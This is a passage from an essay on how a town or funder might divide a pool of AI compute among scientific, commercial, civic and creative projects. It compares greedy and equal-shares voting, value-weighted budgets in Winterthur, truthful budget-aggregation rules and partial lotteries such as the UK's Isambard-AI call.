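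A second version of the greedy rule ranks projects by votes per unit. In the example pool it picks the same six projects as equal shares, so it may be enough for the town to take account of cost, without using personal budgets. Faliszewski and colleagues compared the rules on real votes from seven Polish cities and found similar results when both rules counted projects instead of money. Equal shares left slightly fewer voters with nothing but gave slightly lower average satisfaction.

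The difference becomes clear if the protein team, the climate team and the start-up split their requests into a total of ten applications of 10 units each, and the same 60 residents support all ten. Each application then has six votes per unit, twice as many as the film workshop, so under the greedy rule they use up the pool. Under equal shares, the 60 residents' shares cover six of the applications, and the other 40 residents still get all their projects.

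### Simulations on Warsaw's votes

Warsaw uses the greedy rule and publishes its ballots, so researchers can recount them by another method. *Reduce overspending on the most popular categories*, published on a website run by advocates of equal shares, recounts 54 elections, one for each of the city's 18 districts in each year from 2020 to 2022.

The simulation gave each voter one point and split it equally among the projects that voter had chosen. If a project belonged to several categories, such as education or greenery, the simulation split its points between them. The study then compared each category's share of the votes with its share of the money under the two rules. Equal shares matched the two more closely in almost every district, and in the few exceptions the rules did about equally well.

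The Bielany district in 2020 is the clearest case.

| Category | Share of votes | Share of money, actual | Share of money, simulated equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 35% | 6% | 27% |
| Public space, environment, transit and roads | 34% | 55% | 43% |

Most of the education projects were cheap, such as a summer course, while most projects in the second row were large. The greedy rule ranks projects without regard to cost, so a few expensive winners used up most of the budget. Residents didn't reject the education projects out of a low opinion of education, so this is likely a case of crowding out in a real vote.

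The same measure shows how lopsided the greedy result is in the example pool.

| Kind of use | Share of votes | Greedy rule (units) | Equal shares (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 37% | 70 | 30 |
| Commercial | 23% | 30 | 30 |
| Civic | 25% | 0 | 25 |
| Creative | 15% | 0 | 15 |

*Higher and more equal voter satisfaction*, a companion study on the same website, includes a result that favours the greedy rule. In the Warsaw simulations, the projects the average voter supported received 24 per cent of the budget under equal shares, compared with 27 per cent in the real outcome. However, the average voter supported 6 winning projects under equal shares instead of 4.5, and 93 per cent of voters got at least one project they had chosen, compared with about 86 per cent. The example pool follows the same pattern. With equal shares, the average resident supports 2 winning projects instead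 of 1.8, but those projects receive 44.5 units instead of 60.

These simulations keep the ballots and proposals fixed. Under another rule, people would probably propose different projects and might vote differently. In Bielany, education's share of the vote fell over the three years, and the advocates suggest that proposers may have given up after losing repeatedly. If so, the recount understates how much equal shares would have helped education.

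### Real votes in Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka held the first real vote by equal shares in April 2023. According to *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), 6,586 residents voted on how to spend one million złoty, about €220,000, and 30 of the 64 projects won. The organisers recounted the ballots by the greedy rule and found that it would have left 28 per cent of voters with none of the projects they chose, compared with 18 per cent under equal shares.

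Four projects that would have won under the greedy rule lost, and the money for them went to eleven others. The eleven had 2,414 votes in total, compared with 1,453 for the four. The greedy rule would also have left the southern part of the municipality without any projects.

The organisers also explained why individual projects lost. An educational path cost 100,000 złoty, but its supporters had only 93,900 złoty left when its turn came, because many of them had also voted for a popular scheme to replant green areas. Someone whose project loses under equal shares can therefore learn exactly how far short it fell, unlike an applicant in Canada's GPU competition.

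The team that prepared the Wieliczka analysis included the inventors of equal shares, so the analysis is not independent. It is also weak evidence about unlike goods, because every project on the ballot concerned ecology or the environment. The vote does show that the method can spread money between neighbourhoods, but a ballot that included flood warnings, protein models and theatre would be a harder test of how it handles unlike goods.

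The Swiss city of Aarau came closer to such a test in June 2023, when residents decided how to spend 50,000 Swiss francs. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, 1,800 people voted, each spreading 10 points over at least three projects, and 17 of the 33 projects won. Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024), in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises*, count 35 projects and calculate that only seven would have won under the greedy rule. The third most popular project was among the losers. Flanigan and Volić report that every district of the city got at least one project, whereas the greedy rule would have funded only projects in the centre or for the whole city. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) also found that the winning projects represented more parts of the city and a wider range of preferences.

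Aarau's third most popular project lost to projects with fewer votes because many of its supporters had already got other projects they wanted, and its cost was high for the support that remained. Residents who backed it could reasonably ask for an explanation. The greedy rule is easier to explain, and a town that can't explain its count may lose the trust that a vote should build.

### An independent recount in Amsterdam

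*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023), a student project at the University of Amsterdam, recounted 35 neighbourhood votes from 2019 to 2022. Equal shares moved 17 to 21 per cent of the budget, depending on how the leftover money was spent. It funded more and cheaper projects than the greedy rule. It also did better on every measure of fairness to voters that Nelissen studied, though total satisfaction was slightly lower.

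But the match between what voters wanted for each category and what it received did not improve significantly. This finding seems to contradict the Warsaw result and is more relevant to a town that wants to avoid neglecting any kind of use.

Part of the explanation may be how popularity was measured. The Warsaw simulation split each voter's point equally among the chosen projects, so a summer course counted as much as a new road. Nelissen weighted each voter's choices by cost, which makes a category of cheap projects look less popular. Only 15 of the 35 votes had categories, so a modest improvement might not have shown up. Amsterdam's categories may also have been less lopsided than Bielany's, with little crowding out to correct. Equal shares is designed to represent groups of voters, and it protects a kind of use only when that use has its own group of supporters.

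### Which projects lose under equal shares

Maharjan and colleagues looked for biases in equal shares by recounting 345 real elections and comparing what each type of project received under the two rules.

Compared with the greedy rule, equal shares gave public space projects on average 7 percentage points less of the budget, urban greenery 6 points less and public transport 5 points less. Welfare, culture and education gained, and the share of their requested money that they received rose by 25, 20 and 15 percentage points respectively. The greedy rule over-represented greenery, environmental protection and public space relative to their share of proposals. Equal shares removed much of that excess but slightly over-represented education and culture.

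The study also compared "novelty", which it defined as the projects that win under one rule and lose under the other. Among these, the part of the money going to greenery was 24 percentage points lower under equal shares, and the part going to public space was 21 points lower. Education and culture again gained. Neither "novelty" nor "impact" is a good measure of quality. An unusual idea doesn't count as novel if it wins under both rules. The study measured "impact" by the money and number of wins each area received, so it didn't check whether the summer courses did residents more good than the trees would have.

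The bias matters most for goods that come only in large sizes. A city can't build a tenth of a tram line, and a large model trained with a tenth of the hours it needs may be useless. In the example pool, the protein model loses because of this bias, even though it has as many supporters as any other project. Sixty residents may well have preferred it to both the climate model and the start-up, but they couldn't show that by ticking a box.

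The 60 residents could win the protein model if they all strategically ticked only that project. Each would contribute 0.67 units, and they would give up the other two projects. Flanigan and Volić warn that proportional rules may encourage people to approve only their highest priorities. An advantage of equal shares is that this tactic takes nothing from the other 40 residents in this example, because their units were never available for the protein model.

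The bias may also shrink once people know the rule. Maharjan and colleagues examined Wieliczka and Aarau separately because proposers there knew that the method of equal shares would be used. Public space, greenery and sport lost less than the recounts suggest, and culture and education gained less. Two towns are limited evidence, but the result is plausible because proposers who know the rule have a reason to submit a cheaper version of a park.

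### Unspent money and mixed rules

Equal shares often leaves much of the budget unspent, because supporters of the remaining projects can't cover their cost. Baychkov, Brill and Utke (2026), in *Mixed Voting Rules for Participatory Budgeting*, found that it spent only about 62 per cent of the money on average in 313 real elections with at least 20 projects. Organisers usually raise every voter's virtual budget gradually and recount until the winners cost nearly the whole real budget. This raised average spending to 95 per cent in the same elections. In Wieliczka, it raised each voter's virtual budget from 151 to 313 złoty. About half the voters there had chosen only one project, so much of their money would otherwise have gone unspent.

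Baychkov and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the greedy rule spends the first part of the budget and equal shares spends the rest, giving smaller virtual budgets to voters who already have projects they support. The idea comes from parliaments such as Germany's, where voters elect some members directly and extra seats make the parliament more proportional. Suppose the town gave the greedy rule 60 units and broke the tie in favour of the climate model and the start-up. Their 60 supporters would have used up their parts of the budget, and the remaining 40 units would go to the civic and creative projects. If the protein model won the tie instead, it would use 40 of the first 60 units, and the outcome would depend on how the town handled the other 20.

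These mixtures worked best when the greedy rule spent at least 60 per cent of the budget. Most were nearly as proportional as equal shares and satisfied more voters in total. Part of this came from splitting the budget itself, which stops the greedy rule from buying the most expensive projects.

Their most awkward result for advocates of equal shares is that the greedy rule on its own passed a test of proportionality in most of the 313 elections. An outcome fails the test if a group's part of the budget could have paid for a project that all its members wanted, as well as every funded project that any of them wanted. The greedy outcome fails badly in the example pool, because the 25 civic supporters hold 25 units and get nothing, though the flood-warning tool costs 10. The example pool is an unfavourable case for the greedy rule because its three groups share no project, whereas real voters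 often support a mixture of popular and minor projects. A town could recount its own ballots to see which case it resembles.

The choice between proportional methods matters less. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis, 2026) compares equal shares with a rule based on the work of the mathematician Edvard Phragmén, in which voters earn virtual money at a steady rate and buy a project as soon as its supporters can pay for it. The comparison uses the average number of winning projects that members of a like-minded group support in the worst case. The two rules have the same guarantee, up to small constant factors, and both clearly beat the greedy rule on data from 100 elections. In the example pool, Phragmén's rule funds the same six projects as equal shares.

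### Voting on GPU-hours

No government, funder or town seems to have let residents vote on which projects receive its AI compute. In theory, the method would be fairly easy to apply to compute. The thesis *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) defines the participatory budgeting problem as dividing any resource, such as money or time, and its examples include agencies that fund research proposals.

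The closest existing scheme is Gridcoin, a cryptocurrency that rewards volunteers for running scientific calculations on their own computers. Its users vote on which science projects qualify, in polls that last at least three weeks, and a project needs a majority and a minimum turnout. Gridcoin divides the daily rewards equally among the approved projects, whatever their size or number of votes. Voters have approved nearly every project put to them. They therefore decide which projects are eligible but never have to choose between projects competing for a fixed number of computing hours.

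Other schemes give the choice to insiders or to software. In AI Network's *GPU Sponsorship Program*, an online organisation of investors, researchers and developers chooses by consensus which projects receive GPUs. Banodoco's *ArtCompute* offers artists free GPU hours after an AI review that takes minutes. *Who Decides What Public Money Builds* (Cominassi and Bani, November 2026) argues that Europeans should decide democratically who pays for public AI, who controls it and what it is for. That would settle what a pool is for, but not how to count votes on particular projects.

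#### Smaller awards

Participatory budgeting usually treats a project as all or nothing, because half a footbridge is useless. GPU-hours are easier to divide. Flanigan and Volić describe a simplified model in which the budget can be divided into small units and each voter submits an ideal division. In that model, knapsack voting gives voters no reason to misstate their preferences and finds the division closest to those preferences overall. The model fits a training run better than a footbridge or a year-round advice service.

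Smaller awards would also change the results of equal shares. Suppose the protein team offers a version of its model that needs 20 units instead of 40. Its 60 supporters contribute 0.33 units each, and it wins in the first or second round. The supporters then have enough left for either the climate model or the start-up, but not both, and funding one leaves 10 units. If the climate model wins the tie, the start-up could use those 10 units to train for a third of the hours it wanted. Science would get 50 units and commerce 10, instead of 30 each. The civic and creative projects would be unaffected.

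Equal shares would give applicants a new reason to underestimate the compute they need, because a smaller request takes less compute from each supporter's allotment and is more likely to win. Unlike applicants in Canada, they would be tempted to ask for too little and run out. The town would need technical staff to check the estimates before the vote, as Cambridge's staff check proposals.

Leftover hours are also a bigger problem than leftover money, because a city can carry unspent money into the next year but can't use March's idle chip hours in April. Peters and colleagues suggest that a rule that spends the whole budget may be preferable when the budget is time. A town would therefore want to raise the virtual budgets until few hours remained, then use the rest for smaller projects or partial awards.

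The basic method assumes a single budget, but many pools contain different chips, or donated hours that only some applicants may use. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends the method to projects that must draw on separate budgets, which could help an owner whose cloud credits and supercomputer hours aren't interchangeable.

#### Judging technical proposals

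Most residents can tell whether they want a playground, but few can judge whether a protein model would work or be better than an existing one. Some would probably vote for the project with the most appealing description.

Residents also know things that experts don't. Smart Cities Dive reports that young people at a participatory budgeting meeting in New York said a certain block "felt dodgy in the after-school hours", which city planners hadn't known. A resident of a flooded street may know which warnings people ignore, and a theatre audience may know which recordings matter. This knowledge is more useful for judging the civic and creative projects than for protein research.

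Experts could sensibly decide whether a project can work, and residents whether they want it. But the experts' shortlist could determine the result. Suppose the town put only the five applications with the highest composite scores on the ballot, using weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Residents would see both scientific projects, both commercial ones and the flood-warning tool. The 15 residents who support the creative projects would have nothing to vote for, whatever counting rule the town used. Flanigan and Volić note that researchers have studied shortlisting much less than the vote itself.

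Publicity may also put off some firms, because competitors can learn about a product when a firm explains it to voters. A service that people depend on, such as a benefits assistant, could lose its compute hours if it had to win a vote every year.

#### Beneficiaries who live elsewhere

A new bench mostly serves people who live near it, while a protein model could help patients in any country, none of whom would have a vote in the town. In the example pool, a project needs at least one supporter for each unit it would use, so the protein model needs 40 supporters. It might not get that many if residents thought only of their own gain. The greedy rule has the same weakness because it also counts only local votes.

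The town could invite more people to vote, but that would hurt projects whose supporters all live nearby. Suppose a region of 1,000 voters divides the same 100 units by equal shares. Each voter holds a tenth of a unit, so the 15 residents who support the theatre archive and the film workshop hold 1.5 units between them. The workshop needs 5 units and the archive needs 10, so neither could win without supporters outside the town.

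## Residents voting on values and shares

A resident who can't judge a protein model may still have a clear view of how much compute the town should give to science and how much to theatre. An owner can ask residents about this in two ways. Residents can name the values that projects should serve and give each value a share of the compute, as a committee in the Swiss city of Winterthur did with money for culture. Or they can vote on the split directly, each proposing how to divide the 100 units among the four kinds of use.

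### The culture committee in Winterthur

In 2021 the Stiftung für Kunst, Kultur und Geschichte (SKKG), a foundation for art, culture and history, set up the Kultur Komitee, through which residents of Winterthur give about CHF 400,000 (Swiss francs) a year to local cultural projects. For the 2025 round the foundation invited 250 adults, drawn by lot from the city's population register. Forty-two accepted and 38 stayed. They gave CHF 378,901 to 43 of 121 proposals (Yang and Scheurer 2025, *Komitee Equal Shares*). The total is CHF 500 higher in the foundation's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*.

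The 2024 committee had split its money in half. Members voted online on the first half, which the method of equal shares divided among 17 projects, and then discussed the remaining proposals in groups and funded 18 more. The most popular proposals therefore never came up for discussion. Some members were also unsure whether to follow their own taste or to judge on behalf of the city. The 2025 procedure asked every member to do both, at different times of day:

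1. In November 2024, members spent a day and a half agreeing on eight "impact fields", which describe what they wanted culture in the city to achieve.
2. Each member spread 15 points over the fields online, and a field's share of all the points became its weight. Members also voted on how much of the money the fields should control. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent and averaged 49.5, so they settled on half.
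3. The foundation published the fields in its call for proposals. Members later read about 30 proposals each at home, rated them and noted which fields they served. These ratings didn't count towards the result.
4. On 1 March 2025, 36 members met to decide. In the morning they worked in groups, one for each field, which gave points to the projects that served their field best. Everyone took part in two groups. Fields with more weight had larger groups and more points.
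5. In the afternoon, each member spread 20 points over at least three projects that they personally wanted.

Software then combined the two sets of points. It put half of the CHF 380,000 into equal virtual accounts for the members, about CHF 5,300 each, and the other half into eight accounts for the fields. A project won only if its backers' accounts could together cover its cost, and each backer paid in proportion to the support it gave.

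| Impact field | Weight | Virtual budget (CHF, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and learning | 19% | 36,000 |
| Community and connection | 18% | 34,000 |
| Public space and accessibility | 15% | 28,000 |
| Emotional impact | 13% | 24,000 |
| Support for newcomers | 11% | 21,000 |
| Audience creativity | 10% | 19,000 |
| Nature and environment | 9% | 17,000 |
| Tradition and history | 6% | 11,000 |

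The tradition field could spend about as much as two members, and the curiosity field as much as seven. One winner was a puppet theatre's plan to tour the city's neighbourhoods by bicycle, for CHF 14,893. Seventeen members gave it 37 points and the groups gave it 26, and neither would have been enough alone. Afterwards each member could see a receipt showing which projects their account had helped pay for.

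Accounts for values could help the theatre archive when few voters care about it. In the region with 1,000 voters, the 15 supporters of the creative projects held only 1.5 of the 100 units under equal shares. If the region gives half the pool to values and a fifth of that half to culture, the culture account holds 10 units and the 15 supporters hold 0.75. Together, that is enough for the archive or the film workshop, but not both. If culture had a weight of only 4 per cent, its account would hold 2 units and neither project could win.

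### How much the fields changed

Yang and Scheurer compared the result with two simulated results from the greedy rule, one based on the members' individual points and the other on the groups' points.

| Method | Projects funded | Average grant (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule, individual points only | 35 | 10,855 |
| Greedy rule, group points only | 33 | 11,476 |
| Virtual budgets for members and fields | 43 | 8,812 |

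The committee's method funded more and smaller projects for almost the same money, but the comparison can't show whether the fields' accounts caused this, because the simulations changed both the counting rule and the points it counted. Equal shares tends to favour cheap projects anyway, so a third simulation that applied it to the individual points alone would have been more informative. The committee could also cut any request by up to 20 per cent, and often did.

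The three lists of winners served the eight fields in similar proportions, all close to the weights the members had set. Yang and Scheurer also used the notes members made at home to score how well each list fulfilled the committee's values overall. The real list scored 86.0 and the simulated ones 71.0 and 68.5. But each list scored about 2 points per project, with small projects counting as much as large ones, so nearly all of the real list's lead came from funding more projects.

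The fields had probably influenced the individual votes, because members spent the morning discussing the fields and saw the groups' totals before casting their own points in the afternoon. A town could run a cleaner test by collecting the individual votes first.

Evidence from earlier rounds suggests that the choice of values matters more than the counting. Stauffiger (2025), in *Partizipativ fördern. Gemeinsam lernen*, evaluated the 2022 to 2024 committees for the foundation. City arts officials said in the evaluation that their own criteria would have ruled out between 30 and 50 per cent of the projects the committees funded, so residents with other values reached applicants whom the official funder couldn't.

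The residents may have missed some values. Artists interviewed for the evaluation expected niche work to struggle with a lay committee, and one member worried that a shared list of aims leads to average results and passes over bolder projects. The 2025 fields partly support that worry, since most concern what a project does for its audience and none mentions artistic quality.

### What members thought of it

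Thirty-two of the 36 members who attended answered a survey afterwards. Twenty-two were satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection, 8 were rather satisfied and 2 were rather dissatisfied. On average, they wanted groups to control 48.4 per cent of the budget, close to the half that groups did control. This answer varied little with how much influence members felt they had as individuals. One member thought that individual voices were "somewhat lost" beside the fields, while another, who had been clearly in the minority, was content with the result.

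Members' understanding of the method was more uneven. Several couldn't follow how the software reached its result, which the organisers revealed in a hurry at the end of the day. One member reported that some colleagues hadn't realised that small projects need fewer points than large ones, and so had assigned their points arbitrarily. Fifteen of the 32 said that the method hadn't affected their choices.

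Ten said that it had. One stopped giving individual points to personal favourites, and another left out every project that the groups had already backed strongly. This is sensible, but it means that the afternoon's points reflected more than members' tastes, which were all the design intended them to record.

The study covers one committee of 38 people in one year. Members were volunteers, about six in ten had a university-level education, and the foundation paid each of them CHF 500. Yang helped design the process and Scheurer works for the foundation. The workload limits how far a town could expand the method. Members of the 2024 committee each gave 31.5 hours, even though their process was shorter than those of earlier committees. Every proposal was cultural, so the committee never had to weigh a theatre against a medical model. A town's committee would need fields such as scientific discovery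 and help for people in difficulty, and might find it much harder to agree on their weights.

### Voting on the split of the pool

Residents could skip the projects entirely and propose how to divide the pool. Suppose the town's three groups submit these ideal divisions, in units:

| | Scientific | Commercial | Civic | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of 60 residents | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
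| Proposal of 25 residents | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Proposal of 15 residents | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| **Average** | 50 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| **Median for each use** | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the proposals gives every kind of use some compute. Taking the median for each use, which is the middle value when all 100 proposals are ranked, gives the same division as the greedy rule, because the group of 60 is a majority for every use. Medians also may not add up to the whole pool. If the three groups were equal in size, the medians would be 20, 0, 0 and 0, leaving 80 units unallocated.

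Averaging the votes rewards exaggeration. If the 25 civic supporters ask for 100 units of civic use instead of 80, the civic share rises from 20 to 25 and the scientific share falls from 50 to 45. Both changes bring the result closer to what they want. The 15 creative supporters have the same incentive. If both groups exaggerate, science gets 42 units, although every resident wanted it to have some. The other 60 residents can't respond by asking for less civic or creative use, because they already ask for none.

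In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) looked for rules that remove this incentive. They measure a resident's dissatisfaction by adding up the gaps between the result and that resident's ideal for each use. If the 25 vote honestly, the average differs from their ideal by 30, 18, 60 and 12, a total of 120. If they exaggerate, the total falls to 110. They call a rule truthful if no voter can reduce their own total by submitting anything but their ideal.

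One truthful rule picks the division that minimizes voters' total dissatisfaction. Knapsack voting follows the same rule when the pool is divisible. In the example, it gives 70, 30, 0 and 0. The rule is also efficient, meaning no other division would please some voter more without pleasing another less. But like the greedy rule, it can let a bare majority take the whole pool.

Freeman and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, called independent markets. For each use, it adds the same set of made-up proposals, or "phantoms", to the real ones before taking the median. With 100 voters there are 101 phantoms, at 0, *t*, 2*t* and so on up to 100*t*. The rule starts with *t* at zero, which makes every median zero, and raises *t* until the medians add up to the whole pool.

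In the example, this happens when *t* reaches 0.7 units. For creative use, 85 real proposals are 0 and 15 are 80. The median of all 201 real and phantom proposals is the 101st from the bottom, which is the phantom at 15*t*, or 10.5 units. Civic use gets 25*t*, or 17.5, and science gets 60*t*, or 42. Commerce would also get 42, but nobody proposed more than 30, so it gets 30. The final shares are 42 units for science, 30 for commerce, 17.5 for civic use and 10.5 for creative use.

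If the 25 now ask for 100 civic units, nothing changes, because their civic proposal was already above the median and their scientific one already below it. In other cases a false proposal can shift the medians, but Freeman and colleagues proved that what a voter gains from the phantoms' adjustment never exceeds what the voter loses directly. The proof covers one voter acting alone, so it doesn't rule out a gain for a group that coordinates its proposals.

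### How proportional the truthful rule is

If every resident wanted the whole pool for a single use, independent markets would divide it in proportion to the number of residents who wanted each use. Freeman and colleagues call this a fairly weak guarantee, because most people want a mixture. In the example, the group of 60 makes up 60 per cent of the residents, but science and commerce get 72 units between them.

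An equivalent description of the rule explains why. Every resident gets one credit for each use and can spend all, part or none of it, and the pool is divided in proportion to the credits spent. Residents spend on a use until it has as much as they want or their credit for it runs out. The 60 spend a full credit each on science and about 0.71 on commerce, 103 credits in all. The 25 spend a full credit each on civic use, and the 15 do the same on creative use. Both groups leave their science credits unspent because science already has more than the 20 units they wanted. The 60 account for 72 per cent of the credits spent because they spend on two uses, science, which falls short of their ideal, and commerce, which only just reaches it.

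Officials who write the ballot could therefore help or harm a kind of use by dividing it up. Suppose the town splits creative use into theatre and film, and the 15 ask for 40 units of each. They have two credits to spend instead of one, and creative use as a whole rises from 10.5 units to about 18, at the expense of science and civic use. The average for creative use would still be 12 units.

No rule of this type is both proportional and efficient. Freeman and colleagues proved that only one rule in their family of "moving phantom" rules is efficient, and it gives minorities nothing. They left open whether other truthful rules existed, and *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) still listed the question as unsolved. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), de Berg, Freeman and colleagues found some. But they proved that the known limits on how close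 moving phantoms can come to a fair division apply to every truthful rule that treats all voters alike and all uses alike, and whose result changes only slightly when the proposals change slightly.

Shares also have to be large enough to run actual projects. An average of 18 units for commerce is too small for either commercial application, since the smaller one needs 20. The shares from independent markets would do better here. They could cover the protein model, the factory-inspection start-up, the benefits assistant and the theatre archive, which use 95 units, and the remaining 5 would cover the film workshop. That fit is luck, and the town would still have needed some way to choose the protein model over the climate model and the benefits assistant over the flood-warning tool.

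### Deliberation where the criteria run out

A vote on shares counts what residents already want, but Herlitz and Sadek want public discussion to do more. They divide the choice into two steps. The first narrows the options using criteria that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as religious freedom or priority for people who are worse off. In the second, they argue, public deliberation can generate new reasons for ranking the options that remain.

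For example, residents might conclude at a town meeting that they owe it to the remaining speakers of the dialect to preserve it. If the town adopts this as a commitment, the panel gains a new reason to prefer the archive to the protein model. If the panel instead learned that the last speakers are in their eighties, it would be discovering a reason that already existed. Herlitz and Sadek's argument is most distinctive when applied to reasons that residents create, like the town's commitment.

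Not everyone accepts that the criteria leave the choice open. Eyal (2024), in *Incommensurability and democratic deliberation in bioethics*, discusses the view of Herlitz, Chang and others that reason need not determine how to trade total health against the health of the worst off. Someone who thinks there is a best compromise would want the meeting to look for it, and would treat the residents' conclusion as fallible evidence of what it is.

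There is a little evidence from Winterthur that discussion can give people reasons. Fifteen of the 32 members who answered the survey described some change in their view of culture or the city. One had found it odd that most of the money went on artists' wages, but came to think that paying artists was the purpose of the funding, because art is their job, not a hobby. A change like that could affect how a person ranks a whole class of proposals.

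The best predictor of whether a member gave a project individual points was broad support from groups the member hadn't joined. A rise of one standard deviation in that support nearly tripled the odds. Members may have trusted the other groups' arguments, followed their totals, or picked projects that looked likely to win. Groups also spent much of their time reading proposals for the first time. Yang and Scheurer suggest groups of four to six people with no more than 20 projects each, so that members have time to argue.

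Discussion may also end without agreement. If a commitment to the dialect moves 60 residents, the other 40 will not accept it as a reason unless they think the meeting treated them fairly. In Winterthur, members agreed on the list of fields through discussion but set the weights by allotting points.

### Whether the weights bring back a common scale

One objection to those weights is that a committee that gives curiosity 19 per cent and tradition 6 per cent seems to have decided that curiosity is worth about three times as much as tradition, which people who call the two incommensurable say nobody can do. The results table in Winterthur even had a column that added the groups' points to the individual points as one score. The organisers included it because members wanted to see which projects were most popular.

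But the score column didn't decide the awards, and a weight on a budget works differently from a weight in a composite score. Suppose a folk-custom project earns 10 out of 10 for tradition and 5 for everything else. In a composite score with the committee's weights, its high mark for tradition would raise its total by only 0.3 points, to 5.3, and any project that scored 6 throughout would beat it. With virtual budgets, the tradition group could spend its whole CHF 11,000 on the project, more than the average grant, without persuading anyone that tradition matters more than curiosity. The weight limits how much the group can spend but doesn't determine how its best project compares with another group's best.

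The objection still has some force. A franc from the curiosity account buys as much as a franc from the tradition account, so when a project draws on several fields, their weights determine how much each kind of support counts. The committee also had to choose the weights. Members who believed that no ratio between curiosity and tradition was correct could still agree on how to divide the money, as people with different tastes agree on a household budget, but they couldn't justify choosing 6 per cent over 8 by appealing to the values themselves.

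Members could also gain influence by exaggerating when they set the weights, because each field's weight was an average of their allocations. The 38 members had 570 points between them. A member who wanted to give tradition 3 points but gave it all 15 would have raised its weight from about 6 percent to 8 percent, and its budget by a third. The independent markets rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but the town would then have to explain phantom votes to residents, some of whom may already find equal shares hard to follow.

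## Drawing lots among qualified applications

All residents can understand a lottery, even those who can't follow phantom votes, but few owners would enter every application in one. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the applications they think are too weak, and a draw then decides among some or all of the rest. Britain's rules for Isambard-AI now include such a draw.

### The UK's open call

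The UK government's AI open access call closed in July 2026. Its budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours could cover 160 projects of the smallest size allowed, or five of the largest with a million hours left over.

UKRI staff first check that applications are eligible and within the call's remit. The applicants then review one another's applications, a process called distributed peer review. Each applicant rates up to five other applications from one to five stars. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), UKRI rejects applicants who miss the deadline or keep giving low scores without good grounds. The criteria include ambition, novelty and previous use of GPUs, and a dialect archive would have little GPU use to show.

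Applicants who judge their rivals are tempted to mark them down, so UKRI sorts applications into separate pools, and nobody reviews an application from their own pool. Each pool also has its own budget, because if the pools shared one, a harsh reviewer could still leave more hours for their own pool.

After the reviews, each application goes into one of three tiers. Applications in the top tier get hours first, by draw if they request more than the pool has. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, again by draw if there aren't enough. The bottom tier gets nothing. Suppose a pool has 4 million hours. If the top-tier applications request 3 million, they all get their hours, and the middle tier can draw for the remaining million. If they request 6 million, the draw takes place in the top tier and the middle tier gets nothing. The published rules don't specify the star ratings that separate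 the tiers, or whether every application in a draw has the same chance.

Neither UKRI nor the government seems to have published how many people applied, how many awards were decided by a draw, or which subjects won. Winning projects could start from 24 August 2026, but the call's page, updated in late September, shows only that applications have closed.

The call replaced a smaller one, the Innovator route, which had the same tiers and draw. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offered 2 million GPU-hours in awards of 50,000 to 150,000, enough for 13 to 40 projects. In guidance updated in early November 2025, UKRI (2025) planned to have two specialists in AI and high-performance computing review each application, but by December it had switched to a trial of distributed review. UKRI doesn't appear to have published the results of that round either, and Isambard's *Apply via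 time awarded by UKRI* no longer lists the route.

Unusual applications have to get through distributed review before any draw. According to UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), the Innovator route did not filter reviewers by expertise, so their knowledge depended on who had applied. Universities have been the heaviest users of the British machines, with 414 projects from 43 institutions by Salmon's count. If a theatre archive applied, scientists would probably write most of its reviews, and the draw could not help it if they put it in the bottom tier.

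### Two reasons for a draw

An owner can have two different reasons for drawing lots, and the reason affects which applications enter the draw. One application may be better than another, but the reviewers can't reliably tell which. Or neither may be better, as the small-improvement argument suggests for the protein model and the theatre archive.

A Swiss study provides good evidence that reviews are unreliable. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) examined a 2020 round of fellowships for junior researchers, in which members of five panels scored proposals without knowing one another's scores. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals and 0 if none does. It ranged from 0.31 in science and engineering to 0.50 in biology.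 The panels scored only a middle group, after setting aside the clearest successes and failures, so agreement across all the proposals was probably higher.

Heyard and colleagues also cite a Finnish study in which two expert panels judged the same proposals. The panels' agreement was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Detecting small differences between average scores could take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

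Heyard and colleagues propose drawing lots only for the doubtful cases. A statistical model, which allows for strict and lenient reviewers, estimates each proposal's likely rank and a range around it. The funding line is the rank of the last proposal the budget can cover. Proposals whose whole range lies above the line get money, those whose range lies below it get none, and those whose range crosses it go into the draw. Each range should contain the true rank half the time, a figure that Heyard and colleagues call a political choice, made to keep the draws small. A 95 per cent range would be wider and would put more proposals in the draw.

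Unreliable scores alone don't justify a draw. A proposal that scores slightly higher is still slightly more likely to be the better one, so a funder who cares only about expected quality would fund the highest-scoring proposals. The draw needs some further benefit, such as saving the time panels spend on tiny differences or reducing the effect of prejudice.

If neither of two applications is better than the other, even a large gap between their composite scores should not keep either out of the draw. The draw, which is the second of Herlitz's two steps, should then include every application that no other application beats.

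The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award Explorer Grants, which fund risky ideas that might transform a field. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy et al., 2020) reports that the Council thought scoring such ideas against one another might be difficult or even inappropriate, because nobody can predict how they will turn out. Later results could still show that one idea was better, but no result could show how much medicine is worth giving up for a dialect.

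### Who would enter the town's draw

The two reasons give very different results in the example pool. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the factory-inspection start-up is the last application above the funding line, with 6.3, and the flood-warning tool is the first below it, with 4.9. Unless the reviewers' errors are as large as that gap, the town has no doubtful cases near the line and would hold no draw. The civic and creative projects would then get nothing, as under a plain ranking.

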